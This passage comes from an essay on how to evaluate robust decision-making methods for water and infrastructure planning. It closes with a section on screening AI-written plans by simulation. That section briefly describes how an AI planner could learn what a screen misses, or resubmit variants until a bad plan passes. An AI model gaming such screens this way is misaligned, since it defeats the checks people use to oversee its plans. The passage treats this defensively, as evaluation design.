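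Twelve teams from the competition, which the Dutch water research institute KWR helped run, presented their work in Cyprus in May 2026. KWR's *Picking our battles* (2026) reports that the teams' methods ranged from engineers' rules of thumb to an autonomous AI agent, which came second after a fair amount of custom engineering. The organizers are keeping the full scores for a later paper.

KWR concludes that flexibility is everything and that predicting the future is "a losing game", partly because teams that tried to predict inflation underestimated it 72 percent of the time. But the organizers had written the inflation path, so the figure shows that they imagined more inflation than the teams did. With a different path, the same teams could have overestimated it.

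The competition also used one secret future, so it has the same weakness as a single real outcome. The teams differed in skill and effort as well as method, and since all of them could revise their plans, the competition did not test a fixed plan. The organizers could use the open-source evaluator they promised to run a much better test, assigning several teams to each method at random and running every entry through many secret futures. Each team would have to submit its revision rules in advance, because nobody could revise a plan by hand in thousands of futures.

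## What experiments and surveys of users show

Researchers can randomly assign planning tools to people, which is easier than randomly assigning planning methods to cities. They can also ask officials who have worked with a robust method what they thought of it. These studies end long before any real plan has succeeded or failed, so they mainly show whether the methods change what people understand and choose.

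### A fishery with two displays

In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to explore options with a computer tool and recommend a strategy for a hypothetical fishery. The strategy had to serve several goals under great uncertainty. One version of the tool presented scenarios and the other forecasts. Columbia University's project description, also titled *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, says participants would learn that scientists disagreed about key figures, such as how many fish people can catch each year without depleting the stock.

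Maven's Notebook's *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (2023) covers a talk about the experiment by Andrew Parker, a RAND behavioral scientist who worked on it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the two displays. Of the 79 possible combinations of policies, 18 had a relatively high expected value, which is the average result across futures, weighted by their probability. The researchers had designed five of those 18 to be robust.

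Both groups explored the options in similar ways and found strategies with a high expected value equally often. But the scenario group chose the robust strategies significantly more often. Gong and colleagues attribute this largely to the scenario group's attention to worst-case futures. The forecast group was more likely to agree that they had pictured a single future and planned for it, even though only their display gave likelihoods.

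Because assignment was random, the display is a much more likely explanation for the difference than the participants' experience or caution. But the result supports a narrower claim than the one the researchers set out to test. According to Columbia University, they expected scenarios to help people restructure the decision by designing new options. They planned to leave the best strategy, an adaptive one, off the initial list and mainly measure how often participants discovered it.

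In the published experiment, the groups made different choices but explored in the same way. Parker blurred this distinction in the discussion after his talk, when he said that the scenario group had been more likely to explore the part of the range where the robust strategies lay. Helgeson thinks the main use of many robust methods is to help people come up with plans, and an experiment in which both groups explored alike offers little support for that benefit.

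### Why a robust choice can be a worse one

The project description says the "correct" decision is to find the adaptive strategy. That may well be true in a fishery that the researchers designed so that one strategy would satisfy conflicting goals under a wide range of assumptions. In other fisheries, as with the town's flood defense, whether the strategy is correct depends on how likely the bad future is. A display that steers people toward robust strategies would improve their average results where collapse of the stock is likely enough and worsen them elsewhere. A researcher who counts robust choices would record a success in both cases.

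In the experiment, the scenario group seems to have given up little on average, since it found strategies with a high expected value as often as the forecast group did. But two groups that pick equally often from the best 18 strategies can still have different averages. For example, if the five robust strategies among the 18 were worth 95 on average and the other thirteen 100, raising the share of robust choices from 30 to 50 percent would lower a group's average from 98.5 to 97.5. Many, but not all, fishery managers would accept that loss for protection against a collapse.

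People can also pay too much attention to worst cases. Parker warned that a vivid story can seem more likely than it is because it is easy to imagine. Adding detail can make this worse. For example, a hot, urbanized future may seem more likely than a hot one, although it can't be. If a hot future has a 30 percent chance, an urbanized one has a 40 percent chance and the two are independent, the chance of both is 12 percent.

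The researchers told participants that the scenarios were not necessarily equally likely. Parker said the scenario group found it could guard against unlikely but frightening outcomes at little extra cost. Where such protection is expensive, attention to these outcomes could lead people to overspend.

The forecast display also represents forecast-based planning poorly, because participants had to form a judgment from a screen instead of calculating the best option. Their tendency to plan for a single future is a finding about how people read probabilities. Adding a third group, with a display that showed both probabilities and worst cases, would help researchers tell whether the scenarios or the information about bad outcomes made the difference.

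Parker explained why researchers rarely run such experiments with real decision-makers. Few people make decisions of this kind, their time is expensive, and the tasks are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. A standard calculation shows the size of the problem. Someone who picked blindly among the 18 strategies would choose a robust one 28 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 28 to 43 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, a researcher needs about

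n = 7.84 × (0.28 × 0.72 + 0.43 × 0.57) / 0.15² ≈ 156

people in each group. Few countries have 312 senior fishery managers with an afternoon to spare.

### Scenarios that come from simulations

In RDM, *scenario discovery* is the search for the conditions in which a plan fails. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments and a set of expert interviews that examined how useful people find the results.

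The experiments concerned a conflict between accuracy and clarity. For example, let x be the growth in water demand and y the rise in the price of imported water, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The tested futures cover all combinations evenly, and the plan fails whenever x + y is greater than 1, which is in half of them. An analyst could describe the danger as "both x and y above 0.5". Every future that fits this description is a failure, but it covers only a quarter of all futures, so it misses half of the failures. A scenario defined as "x + y above 1" covers every failure. Statisticians call this *rotating* the axes, because the sum forms a new axis at an angle to the old ones. But the analyst then has to explain to a council what the sum of demand growth and a price rise means.

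Parker and colleagues found that users preferred the more accurate, rotated scenarios mainly when the combined factors were similar in concept. In his later talk, Parker said members of the public liked computer-derived scenarios when they matched simple ideas such as wetter or drier, and that a slightly less accurate scenario might be worth accepting for that reason.

The experts interviewed found scenarios written without a computer easier to understand and most useful for deciding what an analysis should cover. They thought the computer-derived ones contained more relevant information and were better for weighing trade-offs and making choices.

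These preferences help predict which scenarios people will use, but a popular scenario can still mislead them. A council that prepared only for a future with both high demand and high prices would overlook one with x at 0.9 and y at 0.2, in which the plan also fails.

### Experts judging real investments

In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) ran day-long workshops with people who were advising on real projects at a state transportation department, an ocean port and a federal transportation agency in the United States. The agencies invited experts such as freight company owners, transport executives and government planners, and said their views would inform plans for the next 30 years.

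Each expert answered a questionnaire before seeing any scenario. The researchers then assigned the experts to scenarios at random, balancing the types of organization. In the morning, each group discussed its scenario, and its members used poker chips to show which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. In the afternoon, everyone looked at all the scenarios together. The experts filled in the questionnaire again after each session.

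Phadnis and colleagues found only three earlier experiments on how scenario planning affects managers' judgment, all with students. In one, business students became less sure of their forecasts after using scenarios, while in another, psychology students became more sure. The transport experts' confidence barely changed. At the port, 69.5 percent of 285 judgments changed after the experts had seen all the scenarios, but their average confidence went from 0.811 to 0.814. This counts against the common claim that scenarios cure overconfidence.

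Participants' opinions shifted in line with the scenario they had worked on. After the morning session at the port, 47 percent of all changed judgments had become more favorable and 53 percent less favorable. For investments that the group had found useful in its scenario, 63 percent of the changed judgments had become more favorable. For those it had found wasteful, 69 percent had become less favorable.

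The experts were assigned to futures at random, so the assignment told them nothing about how likely each future was. Yet they changed their advice about what the agency should actually build. Some may have had good reasons, because a scenario can reveal uses for a rail line that nobody had thought of. The pattern is also partly circular, since each expert's own vote helped decide which investments counted as useful or wasteful. Still, it suggests that whoever writes the scenarios can influence the advice.

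In the third workshop, 27 experts chose among four ways of investing in each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as border crossings and highway corridors. The options ranged from carrying out specific projects to setting money aside for that kind of infrastructure.

| Option | Share of choices before | Share of choices after all scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least flexible: specific projects) | 65 percent | 50 percent |
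| 2 | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| 3 | 12 percent | 23 percent |
| 4 (most flexible: money set aside) | 7 percent | 11 percent |

Advocates of adaptive plans would hope for this shift toward flexible options, but a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The researchers could not keep a control group to test this, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone. The questionnaire also included a description of how flexible each option was, and after a day spent on uncertain futures, participants could probably guess which answer was expected.

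The 351 pairs of answers also came from only 27 people. If the correlation among each expert's 13 answers is 0.3, the formula used earlier for utilities in the same drought gives an effective sample of

351 / (1 + 12 × 0.3) ≈ 76

With 351 independent answers in each round, the 15-point fall in support for the least flexible option would be about four standard errors. With 76, it would be about 1.9, which is borderline. Comparing the same people before and after recovers some of the precision lost with the smaller sample.

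Half of the final choices were still for the least flexible option. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the experts may have considered American infrastructure so poor that it needed investment in any scenario. If the experts were right, naming specific projects may have been the better decision, and those who moved toward flexibility may have been mistaken. The researchers do not claim to know which choice was better. They argue that nobody can judge scenario planning by the results of a decision, because too many outside factors affect those results, and they asked only whether scenario planning changes experts' judgment.

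### The Inland Empire workshops

RAND surveyed the people involved while helping the Inland Empire Utilities Agency with its water plan. *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) documents the workshops to preserve a record and to improve the approach for later use. The survey results appear in a presentation by Robert Lempert, a RAND scientist who helped develop RDM.

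*Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2008) describes four workshops for agency managers and technical staff, local elected officials and community representatives. The first three compared traditional scenarios, probabilistic forecasts and scenarios that RAND derived from its simulations.

| Statement | Traditional scenarios | Simulation-derived scenarios |
|---|---|---|
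| Provides results that can be used in planning | Agree somewhat | Agree strongly |
| Provides information on how to improve the plan | Agree somewhat | Agree somewhat |
| Is easy to explain to decision-makers | Agree somewhat | Disagree strongly |

These answers fit well with what the experts told Parker and colleagues. But Lempert reports the ratings for the two kinds of scenarios and not for the probabilistic forecasts, which are the more important alternative.

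Participants in the fourth workshop saw the comparison of fixed and adaptive plans. Afterward, 35 percent said the consequences of bad climate change seemed more serious than before, and 40 percent thought bad outcomes for the agency were more likely. However, 75 percent thought the agency was better able to plan for and manage the effects than they had before. Support for saving water sooner also rose.

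The increase in perceived likelihood is odd, because RDM does not estimate how likely each future is. RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) reports that all 200 futures in this analysis had declining precipitation. Some participants may have learned from the climate projections that rainfall was more likely to decrease than increase. Others may have seen 200 dry futures and concluded that a dry future was probable, a mistake much like the one Parker warned about.

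The gain in confidence is also hard to interpret. The participants included agency managers and staff, who were rating their own ability. The participants had also just seen simulations in which the agency always acts on its trigger. If the agency later hesitates, their increased confidence will have been based on a false assumption.

The agency decided to invest more in water efficiency in the near term and to adapt later as needed. This is better evidence of influence than a questionnaire, but it doesn't show that RDM led to a different choice than a forecast would have. RAND reports that the agency expected many local options, including efficiency, to be cheaper than imported water. Early action would save money as well as reduce the risk, so a planner using a forecast and the same cost estimates would also have had good reason to recommend it.

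The agency also used the results to show stakeholders and partner agencies the benefits of actions already in its plan, and to explain why it might go further. This counts as using the analysis, though partly to build support for what the agency already meant to do.

### What people's answers can establish

A well-designed survey can measure several things that matter to an agency choosing a method, but each measurement leaves a question that only later results or a comparison could answer.

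| What a survey can establish | How to measure it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Participants understood the analysis | Ask questions that have a right answer | Whether the analysis was sound |
| They came closer to agreement | Record each party's preferred plan before and after | Whether they agreed on a good plan |
| The agency used the results | Ask which decisions changed, and check its records | What it would have decided otherwise |
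| They considered new options | Compare the lists of options before and after | Whether the new options work better |

Asking people whether they understood is a poor substitute for testing them. Apparent agreement can also hide confusion. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) describes a scenario project at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research that was built around two main uncertainties. Its members interpreted these uncertainties in three contradictory ways, but they carried on and produced several publications that treated them differently.

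Researchers can also ask experts to judge a method that few agencies have tried. In *Evaluating Adaptive Policymaking using expert opinions*, van der Pas, Kwakkel and Van Wee (2012) addressed the costs and benefits of adaptive policymaking, a method for writing adaptive plans, and how well adaptive policies perform compared with fixed ones. They noted that policymakers and other practitioners had developed few such policies and had rarely used the method in real settings.

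Experts can help with practical questions, such as what monitoring would cost or which laws would stop an agency from acting on a trigger. Their views on how well adaptive policies perform are weaker evidence. An expert who has never seen such a policy run for twenty years has to predict how one would do, and advocates of robust methods distrust such predictions. Agreement among ten experts who have read the same papers is also much weaker evidence than ten separate observations.

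### What reviewers found

In the European Environment Agency's report, Lempert and three colleagues at RAND Europe reviewed research on scenario planning. They found "little compelling evidence" for the significant claims people often make about the benefits of scenarios. Their 52 sources included theoretical arguments, laboratory tests, surveys and comparisons of scenario exercises. Only a handful measured whether organizations that used scenarios performed better, and the main one was the study of British water companies and consulting firms discussed earlier.

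The reviewers began with suggestions from scenario practitioners and academics, then followed citations backward and forward. People who work with scenarios are more likely to know of studies that support their work, so this search should have favored scenarios, if anything. That makes the negative conclusion more credible. But the conclusion is only that the evidence was weak in 2009, which doesn't show that scenarios had no effect. It also concerns scenario planning in general, and RDM is only one computer-based relative of that.

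The studies did suggest some ways scenarios fail. Managers may reject a scenario that reveals a threat if they see no way to respond to it. Lempert drew a similar lesson from the Inland Empire workshops and stressed the importance of presenting climate uncertainty together with effective responses. Presenting them together makes an analysis easier to accept, but an agency could also follow this advice by leaving out futures it has no response to.

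The European Environment Agency cites a comparison of 22 scenario studies, half of which included some sudden break with the past. None of the studies based on computer models did. This applies directly to RDM, because its analysts also rely on such models. The tests of Louisiana's master plans had a similar gap.

In a later review, *Decision making under deep uncertainties*, Bonjean Stanton and Roelich (2021) examined robust methods themselves. They ran 26 searches on Google Scholar, screened 2,053 results and analyzed 37 case studies on infrastructure such as water, energy and transport. They concluded that the methods are effective at developing plans for a range of deep uncertainties. Some of the case studies considered laws, politics and other institutional conditions, but most overlooked how the organization works and the experience, values and habits of the decision makers.

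A method judged "effective at developing plans" can still produce a plan that addresses many uncertainties but costs more than it is worth. The search also included only published case studies. An agency that tried a robust method and gave up would probably not have written one, so the 37 cases can't show how often the methods fail in practice.

### How many agencies use the methods

Adaptive policymaking dates from 2001. In *Operationalizing adaptive policymaking*, van der Pas, Walker and colleagues wrote that more than ten years later it was "still considered a theoretical approach" despite many published cases. They tried to make it more practical by working with experts on a traffic safety problem.

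Water utilities have shown interest in the methods, but much of it is in simpler versions. For *Factors influencing the adoption of adaptive policy by water utilities*, Ryan (2022) interviewed utility staff in Australia and the Netherlands, as well as researchers in several countries, and used their answers to build a framework of what hinders and helps adoption. She also reviews earlier work, including interviews by Viera and Malekpour in 2020 with Chilean water utilities, none of which was using the methods.

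Australian utilities increasingly describe their planning as adaptive, but Ryan found that they mostly rely on scenario planning. She found no explicit sign of the computer-based methods in their professional publications. Planners applied a simplified pathways method to hypothetical projects at one utility, Hunter Water, and found economic benefits, but they still relied on assumptions about probabilities.

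The wording of a survey can determine its result. Several Australian utilities will say yes if asked whether they use adaptive planning, but most of them may say no if asked whether they simulate their plans across hundreds of futures to find the conditions under which the plans fail. An evaluator who counted all the utilities that said yes to the first question as users of robust methods would be measuring the reported use of adaptive planning instead.

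Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues catalogue 28 guides and other resources and 16 software tools. They attribute the slow uptake of robust methods partly to scattered resources and the lack of an inventory. That is plausible, and Ryan also found no published guidance for utilities that want to put the methods into practice. But agencies may also have found the methods too expensive, or looked at them closely and decided that their own forecasts were good enough.

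A catalogue of tools can't distinguish between these explanations. Schlumberger and colleagues collected 33 entries through the mailing list of the field's own society, which has more than 1,400 members, and added 16 candidates themselves. This is a sensible way to find tools because the people who build them are on the list, but officials who lost interest probably aren't, so it would be a bad way to find out why an agency doesn't use them.

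Low uptake is also weak evidence about a method's quality. Agencies can ignore a good method for years because their staff don't know it, or adopt a poor one because a funder requires it.

### Who asks and who answers

Satisfied users are usually easier to reach than disappointed ones. If 200 agencies have tried a method and half of them are satisfied, an accurate survey would find 50 percent satisfied. But if 40 percent of the satisfied agencies respond and only 10 percent of the others do, the researcher will receive 40 favorable answers and 10 unfavorable ones, and report that 80 percent were satisfied. Surveying more agencies the same way wouldn't correct this. The researcher would have to start from a list of every agency that tried the method and follow up with those that don't answer.

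Phadnis and colleagues partly avoided self-selection because the agencies chose the experts instead of asking for volunteers. But the agencies had agreed to host a scenario workshop. The Inland Empire agency had also agreed to work with RAND, so its staff were probably more open to the approach than staff at an average utility.

Many of the researchers also had a stake in the results. Lempert co-wrote the fishery experiment, the study of computer-derived scenarios and the European review, and he worked on the Inland Empire analysis. The European review cites the Inland Empire workshops as an example of learning through scenarios, so treating the two as separate support counts the same evidence twice. Jan Kwakkel, who has developed several robust methods, co-wrote the catalogue of tools and both papers on adaptive policymaking. Phadnis and colleagues tested workshops from their own project.

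Developers know the methods well and can get access to agencies that outsiders can't. They have also published results unfavorable to their own methods, including strong disagreement with the claim that simulation-derived scenarios are easy to explain. Schlumberger and colleagues had a second reviewer check the entries for tools that members of their team had helped develop.

A developer can influence a study through its design, and honest reporting doesn't remove that influence. In the fishery experiment, people who favored scenarios helped decide what the forecast display would look like and which strategies would count as robust. A fairer version would let experienced forecasters design that display. Both sides would agree beforehand on how to score the choices, and someone else would choose the futures used for scoring.

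Following participants for longer could improve the surveys. The Inland Empire participants answered right after a workshop, when the analysis was fresh and its authors were still in the room. A researcher with no ties to RAND could go through the agency's later records to see whether its staff checked the gap between supply and demand every five years, and what they did when it grew.

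## What this means for testing plans produced by AI

Most tests so far have had too few cases. AI systems can help by writing many plans with little effort, including a robust plan and a forecast-based plan for the same decision. People can also use robustness tests in a new way, to decide which AI-written plans to carry out.

### Screening plans by simulation

In *robustness screening*, an AI system proposes plans, analysts simulate each plan across a set of scenarios, and people approve only plans that perform acceptably across the set. A water agency could ask for 500 plans, reject every plan that leads to water shortages in more than 5 percent of the scenarios, and let its board choose among the rest.

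Eric Drexler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, has proposed a similar division of labor. In what he calls an *open agency*, generative models produce diverse plans, independent critics help select among them, and separate systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps. The plans have to be written out for others to follow, so people can inspect them and reject any that are poorly explained. His later *Framework for a Hypercapable World* extends structured workflows to AI with superintelligent capabilities. His essay on open agencies does not mention testing plans across a set of scenarios, so that step is an extrapolation from his proposal.

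Researchers on deep uncertainty have mostly used AI for purposes other than producing plans. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) use a language model to draft the simulation. People describe their problem in ordinary words. The model identifies the possible actions, goals and uncertainties, then writes a program that analysts can run across many futures. People check and correct each step. Using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant, the researchers got acceptable programs for the lake problem and for a wind-power company bidding in an electricity market. They added the electricity problem partly because the lake problem is an easy test, since a standard version is public and may have been in the training data.

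Pei and colleagues doubt that language models can plan reliably over long periods, and recommend them as decision aids rather than stand-alone planners. Newer models are more capable than the one they used, and screening can still work when many proposals are bad, as long as it catches them. Another objection to Drexler's approach is that the separate systems will either be too weak to be useful or include one that is dangerous by itself. Screening is also less effective against a planner that has learned what the screen misses than against a careless one.

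A further risk arises when the same AI model writes both the plan and the scenarios used to test it, because it may overlook the same danger in both. Suppose the planner overlooks a particular danger 20 percent of the time, and so does whoever writes the scenarios. If their mistakes are independent, both overlook it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time. If the same model does both jobs, the figure could be close to 20 percent, and in those cases the plan would pass because no scenario included the danger.

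### Assigning short plans at random

Plans can be tested in a proper experiment when they are short, similar and numerous. For example, an AI system could write two weekly stock orders for each of a chain's 300 shops, using the same sales data for both. One order is best for the forecast demand, and the other avoids large losses across many possible levels of demand. Each shop places one of its two orders, chosen at random. Because both are written before anyone knows the outcome, nobody has to invent the rival plan with hindsight.

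By the standard calculation used earlier for the fishery experiment, the number of orders needed for each method to detect a difference Δ is about

n = 7.84 × 2σ² / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the cost of an order. If σ is 20 and the methods differ by 2, each method needs 1,568 orders. The chain would have all 3,136 in eleven weeks.

But eleven weeks would probably include few surprises. If a severe supply failure happens once in ten years, the chance of one during the experiment is only about 2 percent. The result would mostly measure what robustness costs in ordinary weeks. Like the uneventful outcomes in the flood example, it would provide little evidence about the protection robustness gives. The chain would have to run the experiment for years, or include regions whose suppliers have unrelated problems.

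*YUKTI* (Mishra, 2026) proposes a randomized trial for drug marketing. A company would randomly assign matched groups of doctors to either its existing marketing plan or a robust one, then compare new prescriptions after 12 weeks. This would show whether the robust plan beats current practice. To compare the robust plan with one based on a good forecast, the company would need a third group.

### Plans that nobody carries out

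A screen's own record can be misleading because people see results only for the plans they approved. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. Imagine that an AI system proposes 100 plans, 60 pass the screen, and 54 of those succeed. That is a success rate of 90 percent, but it fits two very different screens:

| | Approved plans that succeed | Rejected plans that would have succeeded | Success rate without a screen |
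|---|---|---|---|
| Useful screen | 54 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 64 percent |
| Useless screen | 54 of 60 | 36 of 40 | 90 percent |

With the useless screen, people reject 36 good plans and do no better than if they had picked 60 at random, and they could not discover this from the record of approved plans.

Managers could find out whether the screen is useful by carrying out some of the rejected plans. If failure would do little harm in 20 of the 40, they could run 10 of those, chosen at random. They would expect two or three successes if the screen is useful and nine if it is useless. The random choice matters because managers who picked the plans they liked best would partly be testing their own judgment.

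Carrying out rejected plans to check the screen works only for harmless plans. Nobody should build a dam that failed the screen to see whether it holds. Testers therefore can't find wrongful rejections this way among the plans with the most at stake. Results from the harmless plans may be a poor guide to those, since a plan can fail the screen for being slightly too expensive or for risking a disaster.

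Counting successes can also make a good screen look bad, because a plan that isn't worth its risk, like the town's cheaper flood defense, may still succeed most of the time. An evaluator should record how much each plan gained or lost, and run enough plans to include some bad outcomes.

### Replaying old decisions

An AI model whose training data end before a decision was made can write plans for it without any information about what followed. An evaluator could give such a model the Schiphol planners' files from 1995 and ask it for a robust plan and a forecast-based one. That would avoid the hindsight that weakened the 2007 comparison.

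Most capable models are trained on data from well after the decision, and instructing them to ignore it does not work reliably. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), language models cannot reliably identify which facts from their training are too recent to use. The paper proposes splitting a model's stated reasons into single claims, dating each one and allowing only those from before the decision. This would miss later knowledge that affects the plan but does not appear in the reasons, such as an unexplained provision for a sudden collapse in air traffic. *TEMPO* (2026) uses rewards to train a model to rely only on evidence from before a given date, and lists other remedies, including training models only on text up to that date.

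Search tools and the choice of cases can leak information too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a date-limited search that returned an article about how the Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Similarly, replaying only famous planning failures favors any planner that predicts trouble.

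Even a faint memory of the outcome can distort a replay. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model leakage as a pull toward the true answer. If h is the honest probability, y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and w is the strength of the pull, the forecast becomes

(1 − w) · h + w · y

Recalling a share w of the answer multiplies the gap between forecast and outcome by 1 − w, so it multiplies the squared error, a common measure of accuracy, by (1 − w)². Recalling half of the answer (w = 0.5) therefore removes 75 percent of the squared error, and w = 0.3 removes 51 percent.

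Applied to the flood example, this suggests that leakage would favor forecasting. The forecast-based planner builds the robust defense if the chance of a severe future is above 5 percent. If the honest forecast is 2 percent and the severe future did happen, a pull of just over 3 percent is enough to change the decision:

0.02 · (1 − w) + w > 0.05, which gives w > 0.031

The minimax regret rule ignores probabilities, so a planner who follows it gains nothing from this leak. Even a slight leak could therefore make forecasting look better than this robust method.

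The usual check for leakage is to compare a model's accuracy before and after its *training cutoff*, the date when its training data end, and treat a later drop as suspicious. But when Zhang and Stadie ran a similar comparison on five leading models, using only events after each model's cutoff, four failed although they could not have memorized any of the answers. Accuracy can also fall because a model's legitimate knowledge of the world goes out of date after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie prove that an evaluator cannot separate this effect from leakage using forecasts and outcomes alone, however many questions are added.

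Two proposed checks can detect leakage, where a model has memorized outcomes it is asked to predict. The first is to look for a sudden drop in accuracy at the model's training cutoff. Such a drop indicates leakage because memorized outcomes stop at the cutoff, while legitimate knowledge should go out of date gradually. The second check uses another model that cannot have seen the outcomes but whose accuracy changes over time in a similar way. The evaluator subtracts the change in this model's accuracy from the change in the tested model's accuracy. If the comparison model is too weak, the check exaggerates the leakage, as happened with the old GPT-3.5-Turbo.

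To test these checks, they trained two copies of a model on the same documents about 988 forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. The checks detected the leak in the copy that had seen the outcomes, and a single document per question was enough to improve its score. Among commercial models, they found a sudden drop for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff. They found no significant leakage in several others, but their test could have missed small amounts.

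These checks require hundreds of dated questions, but an evaluator may have only a dozen old plans. The practical course is to test the model on forecasting questions from the same years and assume that knowledge of later events leaks into its plans about as much as into its forecasts. A model trained only on old text avoids this problem, but Zhang and Stadie point out that it may be too outdated to stand in for the one people want to evaluate. Even a replay without leakage produces only the plans, so the evaluator still has to reconstruct their results.

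### A robust choice in a world its author wrote

Mishra's system, YUKTI, uses a language model to turn a description of a situation into a formal problem, then solves it with ordinary optimization software. It gives each uncertain number a range and reports how often a plan remains a sensible choice when the numbers change.

The main test concerns cancer screening. In published randomized trials, mailing people a test kit raised screening by about 15 percentage points, helping them through the process by 10, and text reminders by 8. No trial had tested these measures together. The basic planning model added up their effects, but in the simulation Mishra used to score the plans, each extra measure added less than the one before.

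| Plan | Measures used | Average regret over 800 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the basic model | All three in full | 1.091 |
| Compromise between several goals | Nearly two | 0.407 |
| Robust choice | Only the strongest | 0.021 |

The robust choice cut average regret by 98 percent. Mishra considers the test fair because the planner never saw how the simulated world worked. But about half of the models used to make the robust choice already included diminishing returns, the surprise that Mishra built into that world. The forecast-based plan did not allow for them. A forecaster who thought diminishing returns were as likely as not would also have hesitated to use all three measures.

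The result could be reversed if the measures' effects combined differently. If the effects added up, all three measures together would raise screening by 33 points and the strongest alone by only 15, before costs. If the measures reinforced each other, the robust choice would do even worse. Mishra accepts that the size of the advantage depends on how strongly the measures interact, but claims that its direction holds. The direction also depends on the kind of interaction, which Mishra chose. Simulated tests in general have this circularity, so the 98 percent figure is evidence that preparing for a particular surprise helps when that surprise comes.

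Mishra also used real data from 41,188 telephone sales calls by a bank in Portugal. For each group of customers, the rules chose the type of phone and how often to call. One rule picked the option with the highest estimated success rate, and the robust rule picked the one with the best cautious estimate. When Mishra split the calls at random into planning and testing sets, the robust rule succeeded 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for the first rule and 11.4 percent for the bank's actual choices.

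A random split lets the planner learn from calls made in the same months as the test calls, whereas real planners always have to plan for the future from past data. When Mishra planned from the earlier calls and tested on the later ones, the robust rule had a success rate of 21.4 percent, compared with 24.7 percent for the bank's own practice. Success rates had roughly tripled between the two periods, which the cautious estimates did not allow for. The bank also had not assigned its methods at random, so the customers it called on cell phones may have differed from the rest.

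### The forecasters have improved

Any new test also needs an up-to-date point of comparison. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of the ten best AI bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on the same questions. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
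| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the latest gap is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). A team of all 274 bots did much worse, at −12.08. The same could happen to a large panel of AI critics screening AI plans, because adding weak members can worsen a group's judgment.

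Other comparisons point the same way. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people who have unusually accurate records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and that the forecasters worked largely alone. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. It doesn't apply to the Metaculus results, where people and bots answered the same questions in the same season. In August, de Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI was now close to top human performance, which he had denied a year earlier. He works with a company that builds forecasting bots.

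A fair test of a robust method for short-term planning should compare it with a plan based on probabilities from a good AI forecaster. A method that beats a manager's single best guess may still do worse than that plan. Adaptive plans could benefit from the same forecasts, because many of their triggers depend on predictions a few months ahead, such as the predicted lake levels that determine water releases on the Colorado River.

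It is unknown how much this helps with plans that last for decades. According to Metaculus, the spring questions were about events that would be settled between January and May 2026, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Errors that hardly matter over a few months can grow large over decades. If a forecaster overestimates yearly growth in water demand by one percentage point, the forecast is about 0.3 percent too high after four months and about 28 percent too high after 25 years. A 25-year prediction that an AI makes today also can't be scored until 2051.

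### Where a good record stops applying

If the shops' experiment ran for five years and the robust method did better, the result would be good evidence about stock orders. Applying it to a reservoir would require assumptions that the experiment did not test.

In a long plan, early actions can change how well later ones work, as they did in another of Mishra's simulations. One plan had a robustness of about 0.96 when scored one stage at a time, but the chance that it was the best plan overall was close to zero. The planner had invested too little at the start because the benefit came later. A system could do well on thousands of weekly orders without ever facing this problem.

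Short-term plans are also easier to correct than plans for a reservoir. If an order is too small, the manager sees empty shelves and reorders, so the plan's recorded result includes the benefit of that correction. The evaluator could limit this bias by recording every correction and estimating what would have happened without it.

A water simulation may be less accurate for unusual plans because engineers check it mostly against conditions and policies that have occurred. An AI system may propose something no agency has tried, such as a new way of trading water between cities, and it may score well because the simulation leaves out how people would exploit the plan. The screen's record on familiar plans would not reveal this flaw.

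The record can also get worse as planners adapt to the screen. Say that a bad plan has a 1 percent chance of passing, and that a small change to the plan gives it a fresh and independent chance. An AI system that submits 100 versions will get at least one through with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Developers who reward the system for passing the screen, or analysts who keep asking for another version, would produce the same effect even if the system didn't intend it.

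People running the screen can limit the number of submissions and test the winners once on futures the planner has never encountered. If 1 percent of bad plans also pass on those futures, independently of the first set, the chance of choosing a bad plan that passes falls from 63 percent with the first set alone to about 0.6 percent with both. But a plan that passed because the simulation left something out would pass again, since the new futures run through the same simulation.
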